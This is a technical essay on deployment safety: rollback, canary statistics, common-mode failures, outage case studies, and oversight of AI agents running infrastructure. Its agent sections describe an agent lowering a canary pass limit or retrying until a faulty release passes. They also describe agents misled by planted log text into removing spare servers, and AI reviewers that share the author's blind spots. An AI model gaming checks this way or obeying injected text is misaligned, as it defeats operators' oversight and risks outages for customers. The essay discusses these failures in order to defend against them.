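AWS describes a two-phase method that keeps rollback possible when servers change how they store data. In its example, the format changes from XML to JSON. In the Prepare phase, every server gets code that can read both formats but still writes XML. In the Activate phase, the servers start to write JSON. If Activate fails, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read the JSON already written, unlike the original version. The same method works for messages between servers. To change a heartbeat, the regular signal that a server is alive, from every five seconds to every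 ten, operators first update all servers to tolerate ten seconds of silence, and only then make them send less often. In the opposite order, servers that hadn't changed yet could mistake healthy servers for dead ones.

Testing only the new version doesn't show whether rollback works. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, whose engineers found that a rolled-back system can differ from the original. Before each deployment, they do a test upgrade, roll it back and then test the software again.

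### How many requests a canary needs

A canary deployment starts by sending a small share of the traffic to a few copies of the new version. The operator measures both versions for a set time, then either increases the share or returns all the traffic to the old version. If the canary is an extra copy, all the old copies stay in service and the shop keeps its spare. If it replaces an old copy, the shop has three proven copies and one unproven copy.

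A canary deployment limits how many people a fault reaches. In Google's example, a release that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. But the fault may not appear if the canary ends too early, and rarer faults need longer canaries.

Suppose the old version never shows a certain error and the new version shows it in a share p of requests. If requests are independent, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the operator needs

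(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a fault that hits 0.1% of requests, p is 0.001 and n is about 3,000. A canary that receives 10 requests a second, roughly 1% of the shop's peak traffic, reaches that number in five minutes. About three customers would see the error. If the shop had released the new version to everyone, about 270 would have seen it in the same five minutes.

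One error proves little if the old version also fails now and then. Suppose the old version fails at a rate p₁ of 0.1% and the new one at a rate p₂ of 0.2%. The operator now has to compare two rates, both of which vary by chance. With n requests to each version, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

A test at 5% significance gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. To achieve that, it ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, the real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

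n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The bracket comes to 0.002995 and the denominator to 0.000001, so n is roughly 23,500 requests per version. At 10 requests a second, that takes about 39 minutes. By then the operator can expect around 23 errors from the old version and 47 from the new one.

| Fault in the new version | Requests to the canary | Time at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
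| 20% fail, where none failed before | 14 | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.1% fail, where none failed before | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| Failures rise from 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours |

The first two rows use the 95% formula, and the rest use the comparison. Smaller differences require a much larger n to detect because n grows with the square of the precision required. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore treats the canary phase as a screen for severe problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtler comparisons to later stages with more traffic.

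The shop can save some time by comparing the canary with all of the old version's traffic instead of an equal sample. The old rate then has almost no chance variation, so the canary needs about 15,800 requests, or 26 minutes.

The test is also less reliable because requests are not really independent, since one customer with a faulty app may retry 50 times. Errors are only one measure, and Google recommends choosing the few that best reflect what users notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. If an operator tested twelve independent measures at 5% significance, a good release would fail at least one 46% of the time. Real measures tend to move together, which lowers that figure, but an operator who wants few false alarms still has to set stricter limits for each measure, which requires more traffic.

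### What a canary misses

Some faults appear only under full load. Suppose the shop's database accepts 150 connections. Each old payment copy opens 20, and each new copy opens 50 because of a careless setting. Four old copies and one canary open 130 connections, which works, but four new copies would need 200. Sending the canary more requests would not reveal the fault, because it depends on the number of new copies. Google warns that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary is likely to miss them at a quiet hour like 4 a.m., even though that is when the shop has the most room for a change.

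Other faults need time to appear. If the leaky payment release from the earlier incident took two days to fill its memory, it would pass a 39-minute canary. A fault in a month-end job could take weeks to show up.

The hardest faults to detect are in components that both versions share. If the canary writes damaged orders to the database, the old copies will read them and fail too. Errors then rise in both versions, so comparing them shows no difference. Google therefore advises operators to also check fixed targets for the whole service, such as the share of all payments that must succeed. A shared database can also make a healthy canary look faulty, because a slowdown affects whichever version is using the database at the time.

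*Canary analysis*, an older Google Cloud article by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation service Waze that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large benefit from one method, though most incidents would remain.

A canary also does nothing for a change that never goes through it, and Cloudflare had two large outages for that reason.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

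Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of those sites began showing error pages. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the failure to a change in a database's permissions.

Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a list of traits that help tell bots from people. After the permissions changed, the query returned duplicate rows. The list usually had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit for the software handling customers' traffic, and that software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began.

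Cloudflare had been applying the permission change to the database gradually. But each new list went quickly to the entire network, so a staged change in one system caused an unstaged change in another. The staging also made the failure harder to diagnose, because a list could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

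Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and the older one gave every visitor a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. As a result, customers who blocked likely bots turned away real people. A canary that counted only errors would not have caught the bad list on that version.

The next outage came on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer for inspecting requests when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it (Cloudflare, 2025). They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change exposed a years-old bug in the older traffic software, and sites accounting for about 28% of the web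 traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors for about 25 minutes.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type. After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to roll out such changes in stages, but it had not finished the work.

A small first stage would probably have caught both faults. In the December case, ten requests would have given a 95% chance of seeing an error if they had resembled the traffic as a whole. But the bug affected only customers who used both the older software and a particular set of security rules, so a first stage without any of these customers would not have revealed it.

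Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks later, describes a staged rollout that covered software but not configuration. New software went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans, and the system automatically reversed a release if measurements showed a problem. Configuration changes skipped these steps because the company wanted to respond to attackers within seconds. The plan was to put configuration through the same process, with the team that owns each service defining in advance what counts as success, how the rollout proceeds and what happens if it fails.

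Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into packages and releases them in stages, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. If the traffic software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous one, it generally lets traffic through without the feature that depends on the file. The company expects that a repeat of November's fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

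The reform itself led to an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the manual removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, so the server returned every block and the program began deleting them one after another. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Full recovery came more than six hours after the outage began.

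Because the deletions were gradual, three quarters of the blocks survived. But the program had no health check between deletions, so it did not stop by itself. At its average rate of 22 blocks a minute, a check after the first 1% would have halted it in about two minutes. Cloudflare's remedies include an automatic stop for withdrawals that are unusually fast or broad. An infrastructure agent that deletes resources in a loop needs a similar stop.

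### When an agent runs the rollout

Deployment tools already automate rollouts, and a canary with fixed limits doesn't need a language model. An agent adds judgment, because it can choose which metrics to check, decide that a bad reading is noise, or conclude that a release is urgent enough to skip a stage. Any of these decisions can let a bad release through.

The people responsible for the service should set the success measure before the rollout starts, as in Cloudflare's process. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to an open-source release tool, suggests a score of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, and recommends that operators keep refining these limits. Refining them between releases is sensible, but if an agent lowers the pass limit to 90 because its current release scored 93, the limit no longer tests that release.

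Repeating the test has a similar effect. Suppose a canary has an 80% chance of catching a certain fault, and the agent tries again whenever the canary fails. The faulty release then has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of passing at least once in three attempts. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because retrying after a failure is reasonable in most of the agent's work and a failed canary can be a false alarm. The rollout system should therefore count attempts across retries and require either a changed release or a human decision after a failure.

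An agent can still help choose measures. If it has read the code and found that the release changes refunds, it can propose tracking failed refunds, which the standard list may not include. Letting the agent add measures but not remove or loosen them keeps that benefit, though it also causes more false alarms.

The agent, the monitoring software and any engineer on duty should all be able to stop a rollout, even if fewer of them can continue one, since an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. But pausing a Kubernetes rollout halfway leaves both versions running. While it is paused, Kubernetes doesn't check it against the deadline for reporting a stall, and nobody can roll it back without resuming it first. An agent that pauses a rollout to investigate and then loses track of it could leave the service short of copies with no alarm. It is safer to stop a rollout by sending all traffic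 back to the old version, as long as that version can still read the data.

The agent may also fail partway through a rollout. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for canary releases of new skills in robots controlled by a language model. If the program supervising the canary crashes, the system restores the old version before it reports the error, so a half-tested skill doesn't stay active. The paper tests this design in simulation with 50 deliberate crashes. A cloud rollout needs an equivalent rule, carried out by a component that keeps running if the agent fails.

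Whether an agent may judge its own canary is a harder question. Even an honest agent can check the wrong thing, because the belief that led it to make a change also guides its evaluation. Suppose the shop's agent decides that a memory leak is slowing payments and deploys a fix. If it then evaluates the canary, it will naturally check memory, find it stable and approve the release, even if the fix has broken refunds. A second agent, like the verifier in Malik's system, starts without that history, though it may share other blind spots if the same model runs both.

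Ordinary software can decide whether a rollout continues by applying limits the team has set, so the agent isn't needed for that decision. AWS's container service, for example, can run external checks before it moves production traffic, including one that waits for a person's recorded approval, and it rolls the release back if a check fails. The agent is more useful after a failure, when someone has to work out whether the release or a shared database caused the errors. It can investigate and recommend another attempt without having the authority to start one.

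Cloudflare divides the work similarly in its code reviews. AI reviewers compare each change with the company's written engineering rules, and a possible violation triggers an additional manual review. The AI can make a change harder to release, but changes it approves still go through a staged rollout.

New versions of the agent need the same treatment. AWS advises operators to start them on 5% to 10% of traffic and to keep a record of the last configuration known to work, which may not be the most recent one. An infrastructure agent's traffic consists of incidents and change requests, which are far less frequent than payments. At 100 changes a day, a new version would need a month to reach the 3,000 cases that the payment canary processes in five minutes, even if it handled every change.

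## When the original and the replacement fail together

Running old and new payment copies side by side helps the shop only if one can keep working when the other fails. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent copies at once. If the old and new copies log in to the database with the same password and it expires, both stop taking payments, even if the agent followed every step of make-before-break.

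The condition for preserving redundancy, C(t) − m(t) ≥ D(t), allows for the loss of only the largest unit. A change can satisfy it at every moment and still end in an outage if one cause removes three units. Overlap can create such a cause, because connecting the replacement to a working system may disturb whatever is already there. A new network device disrupted US air traffic control this way in November 2026.

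### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to account for shared causes in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that a unit fails in a given period, and let β be the fraction of its failures whose cause also disables the other unit. For two units,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers one shared event, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Independent units would both fail with probability 0.0001, so a 10% share of common causes makes a double failure about eleven times as likely.

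| β | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

If failures are independent, adding a third unit makes a total failure 100 times less likely. If β is 0.1, a third unit lowers the risk by only about 7%. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 with just two units lowers it by more than 80%. Looking for shared causes is therefore usually a better use of money than buying another unit.

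The model overestimates the risk for large groups because it counts every shared cause as disabling every unit. More detailed versions have separate parameters for causes that disable, say, two units out of four. β is also hard to measure because common-mode failures are rare. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives engineers a checklist that produces hardware values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on how well they have separated the units. For software faults, β can be close to 1 when two copies of one program receive the same input, since an input that crashes one will usually crash the other.

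### Looking for shared causes

Engineers first list everything each copy needs to work. They then trace each item to its source and look for sources that more than one copy depends on.

| Shared item | How it could disable all the payment copies | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power | All the servers draw on one circuit | Where each cable ends |
| Place | A fire or flood reaches the whole room | Which building and room each server is in |
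| Software | All copies run the same faulty release or security tool | Versions, including those of background tools |
| Credentials | One certificate expires for every copy at midnight | Who issued each one and when it expires |
| Control plane | One bad instruction reaches every copy | Whether one command can change them all |
| Maintainer | One person makes the same mistake on each copy | Who last worked on each one |

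Diagrams go out of date, so operators also switch off one power feed or one supporting service to see which copies stop. The search should include backups, because a backup stored with the original can be lost with it.

Maintainers are an easily overlooked cause of simultaneous failures. In May 1983, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 lost their oil on the way from Miami to Nassau. Mechanics had fitted the same small part to each engine without its rubber seals. The crew shut down one engine, the other two failed, and the plane glided for several minutes before the crew restarted the first engine and landed in Miami. Having three engines protects against a worn bearing in one of them, but not against a maintenance error repeated on all three.

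US rules for flights far from any airport now generally bar airlines from servicing the same critical system on more than one engine during a single maintenance visit. If an airline can't avoid this, either different technicians must work on each engine or a second qualified person must directly supervise the work. In both cases, the airline must test the system afterward.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

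Software engineers hoped to avoid shared bugs by having different people independently write programs for the same task. A system could run three of the programs and take the majority answer. If the programmers' errors were independent, two programs would almost never fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's.

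Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their errors were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

The programmers had not copied each other, and many of their mistakes were different. The mistakes still overlapped because some inputs were harder than others. For example, some programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision when the angles are small.

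Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this effect mathematically a year earlier. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs then both fail with probability

p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on half of those, and nobody fails on the rest. Then p is 0.005 and independence predicts a double failure on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

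Supporters of using multiple versions, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method, objected that the programmers were students and that the development process was too loose. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never said that extra versions were useless. Their data supports the claim that extra versions can help. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three, voting, failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. A later experiment with 20 programs from four universities also found more shared failures than independence would predict, so that finding has held up. How much extra versions help is less clear, because six of the original programs never failed in testing, and voting would not have improved on any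 of them.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs inside the core of the Windows operating system. The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out small files describing new kinds of attack, which went to every customer at once.

One of these files went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. It contained a rule that used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The new rule needed a specific value, so Falcon read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it also expected 21 values.

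Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help machines that were already stuck. Often someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Some machines had encrypted disks that needed recovery keys, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled 8.5 million Windows devices.

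A company with a main server and a standby, both running Windows and Falcon, could lose both within minutes. Setting Falcon to stay a version behind didn't help, because the file bypassed that setting. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes. A standby that is switched off is harder to trust than an active copy, but it can't receive a bad update.

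CrowdStrike corrected the count, added a check on the length of the list, and began releasing such files in stages. Cloudflare adopted the same remedies for configuration after its own outages.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud runs in many regions, and customers often use two so that one can take over if the other fails. Every request to Google's APIs, in any region, passes through a system called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and enough quota.

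According to Google's incident report, engineers added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May. They released it region by region, as they should have. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet, so the faulty code never ran during the staged release.

On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed in all regions at about the same time. It then restarted, read the same policy, and crashed again.

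Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. The largest region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Its copies of Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on, because they didn't wait for random intervals before retrying. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour late.

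A customer with copies of its payment system in two regions had separate buildings, power and machines, but both copies shared one set of policy data. The outage also reached companies that didn't know they relied on Google. Cloudflare, for example, lost a storage service for almost two and a half hours because part of it ran on Google Cloud.

### The US air traffic network failure of 13 November 2026

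On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours because controllers could no longer rely on their radar and communications. The failure began during a routine upgrade in which L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with optical fiber. At some sites, L3Harris installed a Juniper device, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that lets older and newer parts of the network communicate.

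NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's account to Congress. A technician tried to install the device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. L3Harris tried again on 13 November. The main fiber line had an unnoticed fault, and the device could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

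The FAA put the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). That would be a light load for modern equipment, but much of the network used Cisco routers from the early 2000s. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the new routers stayed up while the old equipment became unstable (quoted in Burke, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, 2026). Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines (ABC News, *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*, 2026). The backup lines didn't help because the same flood reached them.

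#### Whether old and new equipment ran side by side

Old and new equipment were certainly running together across the network. In El Dorado, Bedford's account of a flood on the backup copper line implies that an old line was still connected while the technician installed the new device. The FAA paused further installations and turned off the Juniper routers already in place, according to MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). Turning them off suggests that those sites had another way to connect. It is unclear from the officials' statements whether the old router in El Dorado was still carrying that site's traffic, so this may not have been a complete case of make-before-break.

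The officials and the contractor agree that the upgrade set off the failure, but they disagree about the underlying fault. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent move from copper to fiber. Bedford blamed bad installation and configuration, and a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. HPE says its device did what the installer had configured it to do. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy also cited inadequate monitoring, and his department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including what the company disclosed about testing before deployment. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* that the root cause analysis was still preliminary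 on 1 December.

No AI agent is known to have caused the failure. ABC News describes the installer as a human technician who had done the same work many times.

On this evidence, adding the new device triggered the failure, which didn't depend on removing anything. If the technician had disconnected the copper line first, El Dorado might have lost its connection, but the flood might not have been able to reach the rest of the network. That doesn't make break-before-make the better rule here, because the technician skipped the checks that make-before-break requires. The fiber was faulty, and the device had not passed any test when it joined the live network. It would have been safer to stop after the failed configuration and test the device on an isolated section. An agent that keeps trying until a command succeeds could easily make the same mistake.

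The earlier installations offered only limited reassurance. Officials said that L3Harris had installed at least 68 such devices without problems, although a router installed in Texas a few weeks before had also malfunctioned. By the 3/p formula for canaries, 68 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 4%. They are also weak evidence about a site with an unusual combination of faults.

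#### How many flights the failure affected

The most precise figure is for Saturday 14 November, when airlines canceled more than 6,400 of 41,000 scheduled flights, or about 16%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Air Travel Remains Disrupted Sunday as 2,000 Flights Are Canceled* (2026) takes the figure from the Associated Press, which cited the tracking company FlightAware.

The best available total for the whole episode is about 18,000 cancellations from 13 to 16 November. This figure also comes from FlightAware, via the news agency UPI and Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), and probably includes some flights that airlines would have canceled anyway. Burke gives a figure of nearly 10,000, and *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) gives "nearly 20,000", but neither states a period or source.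 Delays are counted separately, and *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports more than 10,000 on the Friday alone.

### Causes that agents add

Agents can fail together for all the reasons that other software does, and they add several of their own.

Many agents may run on one language model, so having a separate agent in each region doesn't protect against a mistake they all make. Suppose the shop has payment copies in two regions, each with its own agent, and the monitoring software breaks and reports no traffic. If the model accepts the reading without checking it, both agents conclude that one copy is enough and remove the rest. An attacker could cause the same failure by planting misleading text in a log that both agents read.

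A single agent may also change both the original and the replacement. If it misunderstands a security setting, it can create a faulty new copy and then "correct" the old ones to match. This is the Flight 855 problem, but aviation's remedy of using a second technician doesn't transfer directly. A second technician may have different habits, while a second agent running the same model with the same instructions is more likely to repeat the mistake. The shop gets better protection by leaving the old copies untouched until the new one has carried real traffic.

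Review by another agent has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent makes 20 faulty changes a week. A reviewer that shares none of the agent's blind spots and misses one faulty change in ten lets two through. If half of the faulty changes come from blind spots the two share, the reviewer misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, so 11 get through. The reviewer may look equally thorough in both cases, since it still writes a careful explanation for each approval.

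A model upgrade can change how every agent behaves on the same day. If the old model handled "replace this server" by adding the new server before removing the old one, and the new model removes first, dozens of services lose their spare capacity during routine work. Engineers may take a while to suspect the model because no one has changed the services or the agents' instructions. Operators who use a model through a vendor can reduce this risk by requesting a specific version instead of the newest one, for as long as the vendor keeps that version available.

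### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger, more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

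The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of β. It matters most for a system that compares two answers and calls a human when they differ. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would agree on a wrong answer in 0.33% of cases, and the comparison would miss it. If instead both are wrong in 5% of cases and agree in 60% of those, the comparison misses a wrong answer in 3% of cases, about nine times as many.

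*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models grading other models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. It also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests.

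These studies used exam questions and general requests instead of infrastructure changes, and the models are older than those that run agents in late 2026. The correlation for a bad database migration could be quite different. Still, an operator has no good reason to assume it is zero, and the results from Knight and Leveson's students suggest it would be well above zero even for models that shared only the task.

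### What a second model costs

An operator could use different models for different agents, in the hope that they fail at different times. The CrowdStrike update is good evidence for this approach, because Macs and Linux machines survived it. But the mixture of old and new routers seems to have contributed to the air traffic failure, and two kinds of agent working on one system can also misread each other's half-finished changes.

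A second model needs its own instructions, tests and upgrades. Splitting the work between two models also makes rare faults in each take longer to find. If they share the shop's 100 daily changes equally, a new version of either needs two months instead of one to handle 3,000 changes. A weaker second model may also cause more failures than it prevents by being different from the first.

A different reviewer is cheaper than a second fleet of agents because it needs only read access. In the example above, suppose a reviewer from another developer shares a quarter of the author's blind spots instead of half. It would miss five faulty changes because of those shared blind spots and, on average, 1.5 of the other 15, so six or seven would get through each week instead of 11. This reviewer would probably be worth the price for changes to payments or customer data, but not for restarting a test server.

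The reviewer that differs most from the agent may be a short program rather than another language model. A program that counts healthy copies before each removal can't judge whether a migration plan is sensible, but its check doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent argues for removing the last spare. Bad monitoring data is the main thing that could make both the program and the agent fail, so the program should count the copies itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

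### Upgrading the agent in stages

Make-before-break also applies to upgrades of the agent itself. An upgrade may replace the model, but it may also change the agent's instructions, tools or stored notes on past incidents, all of which affect its behavior and which some agents can now edit themselves. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for such edits in which the agent may suggest any change but doesn't control the tests that determine whether the change becomes permanent.

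The operator freezes the new version before the test so that nobody can adjust it, then tests it on cases that weren't used in its development. To pass, the new version must beat the current one on at least one goal chosen in advance, by a margin δ large enough to matter. It also must not be worse than the current version by more than a small margin ε on any protected ability. For an infrastructure agent, one protected ability could be keeping a spare copy throughout a replacement. Fixed requirements, such as limits on permissions, apply separately, and a high score can't compensate for breaking one.

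Lonkar compares the protected abilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. Suppose the reference keeps a spare in 99% of test replacements and the operator allows a loss of half a percentage point at each upgrade. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, the figure could fall to 94% after ten upgrades even though every upgrade passed its test. Comparing each version with the fixed reference would limit the total loss to half a point.

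The tests need many cases. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray by chance. For n paired comparisons with scores between 0 and 1, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

√(2 ln(20) / n)

If both versions score equally well in the test, ruling out a loss of five percentage points takes about 2,400 cases, and ruling out a loss of one point takes about 60,000. The full method needs more, because it also checks the automatic grader against a more trusted one and allows for several measures and repeated attempts. Most of these cases would have to be simulated, since a single company doesn't have 60,000 real incidents. Lonkar supports the method with proofs and a statistical simulation but has not tried it on a working agent.

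Once a new version passes, it can start by proposing changes to live systems without making them, while engineers compare its proposals with the old version's actions. It can then take over a few low-risk services. Only one version should control each service at a time, so that the two don't make conflicting changes.

The operator can split one service's copies between the old and new versions of the agent, but the service must be able to handle its load without the copies the new version controls. If the new version controls two of the shop's four payment copies and wrongly removes both at peak load, a third of payments fail, so it may control only one. The operator should also avoid upgrading the author and the reviewer together, because both could then gain the same new blind spot.

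The old version of the agent, including its instructions, tools and notes, has to remain available until the new one has handled a reasonable variety of incidents. Keeping only the old model isn't enough, because an old model with new instructions may behave like neither version. Lonkar points out that returning to the earlier configuration still can't reverse what the agent has already done outside it. For example, if the new version deleted the customer table, switching back to the old agent wouldn't restore it.

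## Deletion, rollback and changes that cannot be undone

Deleting a table is harder to undo than many other mistakes an agent can make. How much checking a command needs depends largely on whether anyone can undo it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for AI agents that use software tools. It sorts the effects of commands into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the shop | What remains after the undo |
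|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An opposite command restores the earlier state | Sending traffic back to the old copies | Payments that failed in the meantime |
| Compensatable | A new action offsets the effect | Refunding a double charge | Two extra lines on the customer's statement |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores or offsets the effect | Deleting the only record of today's orders | The whole loss |

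Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the surrounding system as well as the command, so an agent can't tell from the command's name. Railway, a cloud hosting company, used to give customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but only if they had deleted it through the company's website. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the same deletion sent through Railway's API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately and could not be undone.

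### Why the check must hold at the moment of removal

In a make-before-break change, the first three steps are usually easy to undo. The agent can delete the replacement it just made, repeat a check, or return the load to the original. Once the agent removes the original, the shop depends on the new version and whatever backups exist.

A check made too early can be as bad as no check. Suppose an agent confirms at noon that the blue environment receives no traffic, then asks an engineer to approve deleting it. At 12:20 a colleague finds a fault in the green environment and switches all customers back to blue. At 12:30 the engineer approves the request, relying on the noon check, and the agent deletes the blue environment while it is serving all customers.

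If events that would spoil the check happen at random at an average rate λ, and the agent waits a time τ between check and removal, the chance that the check is out of date is

1 − e^(−λτ) ≈ λτ when λτ is small.

If such an event happens once every ten hours on average, the chance that one falls between the check and the removal is 1 in 36,000 for a one-second gap and about 5% for a 30-minute gap. If the shop makes 50 removals a day, this would happen about once in two years with the short gap and more than twice a day with the long one. Human approval lengthens the gap, so the check has to run again after the approval arrives.

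Repeating the check narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the agent first has to prevent anything new from using the original, for example by taking blue off the router's list of allowed destinations. It then waits for existing users to finish, checks that none remain, and deletes. Nothing can start to use blue after the check, so the result stays true. But the colleague can't switch back to blue without putting it back on the list, so this step should wait until the team no longer wants blue as a fallback.

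### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

A stale check of this kind caused one of the largest cloud outages of 2025. An automatic clean-up, run by conventional software rather than an AI agent, deleted the address records of DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a race between two copies of one program.

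Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory, which returns the addresses of load balancers. AWS constantly updates the DNS records. A program called the Planner periodically writes a new plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in three availability zones and apply the plans.

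Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, retrying whenever another Enactor is updating the same one. When it finishes, it deletes any plan that is much older than its own. The plan numbers in this table are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan behind the main address |
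|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 100 is the newest, and starts | Has not started | 99 |
| 2 | Falls far behind because of retries | Applies plan 140 to every address | 140 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | Starts its clean-up | 100 |
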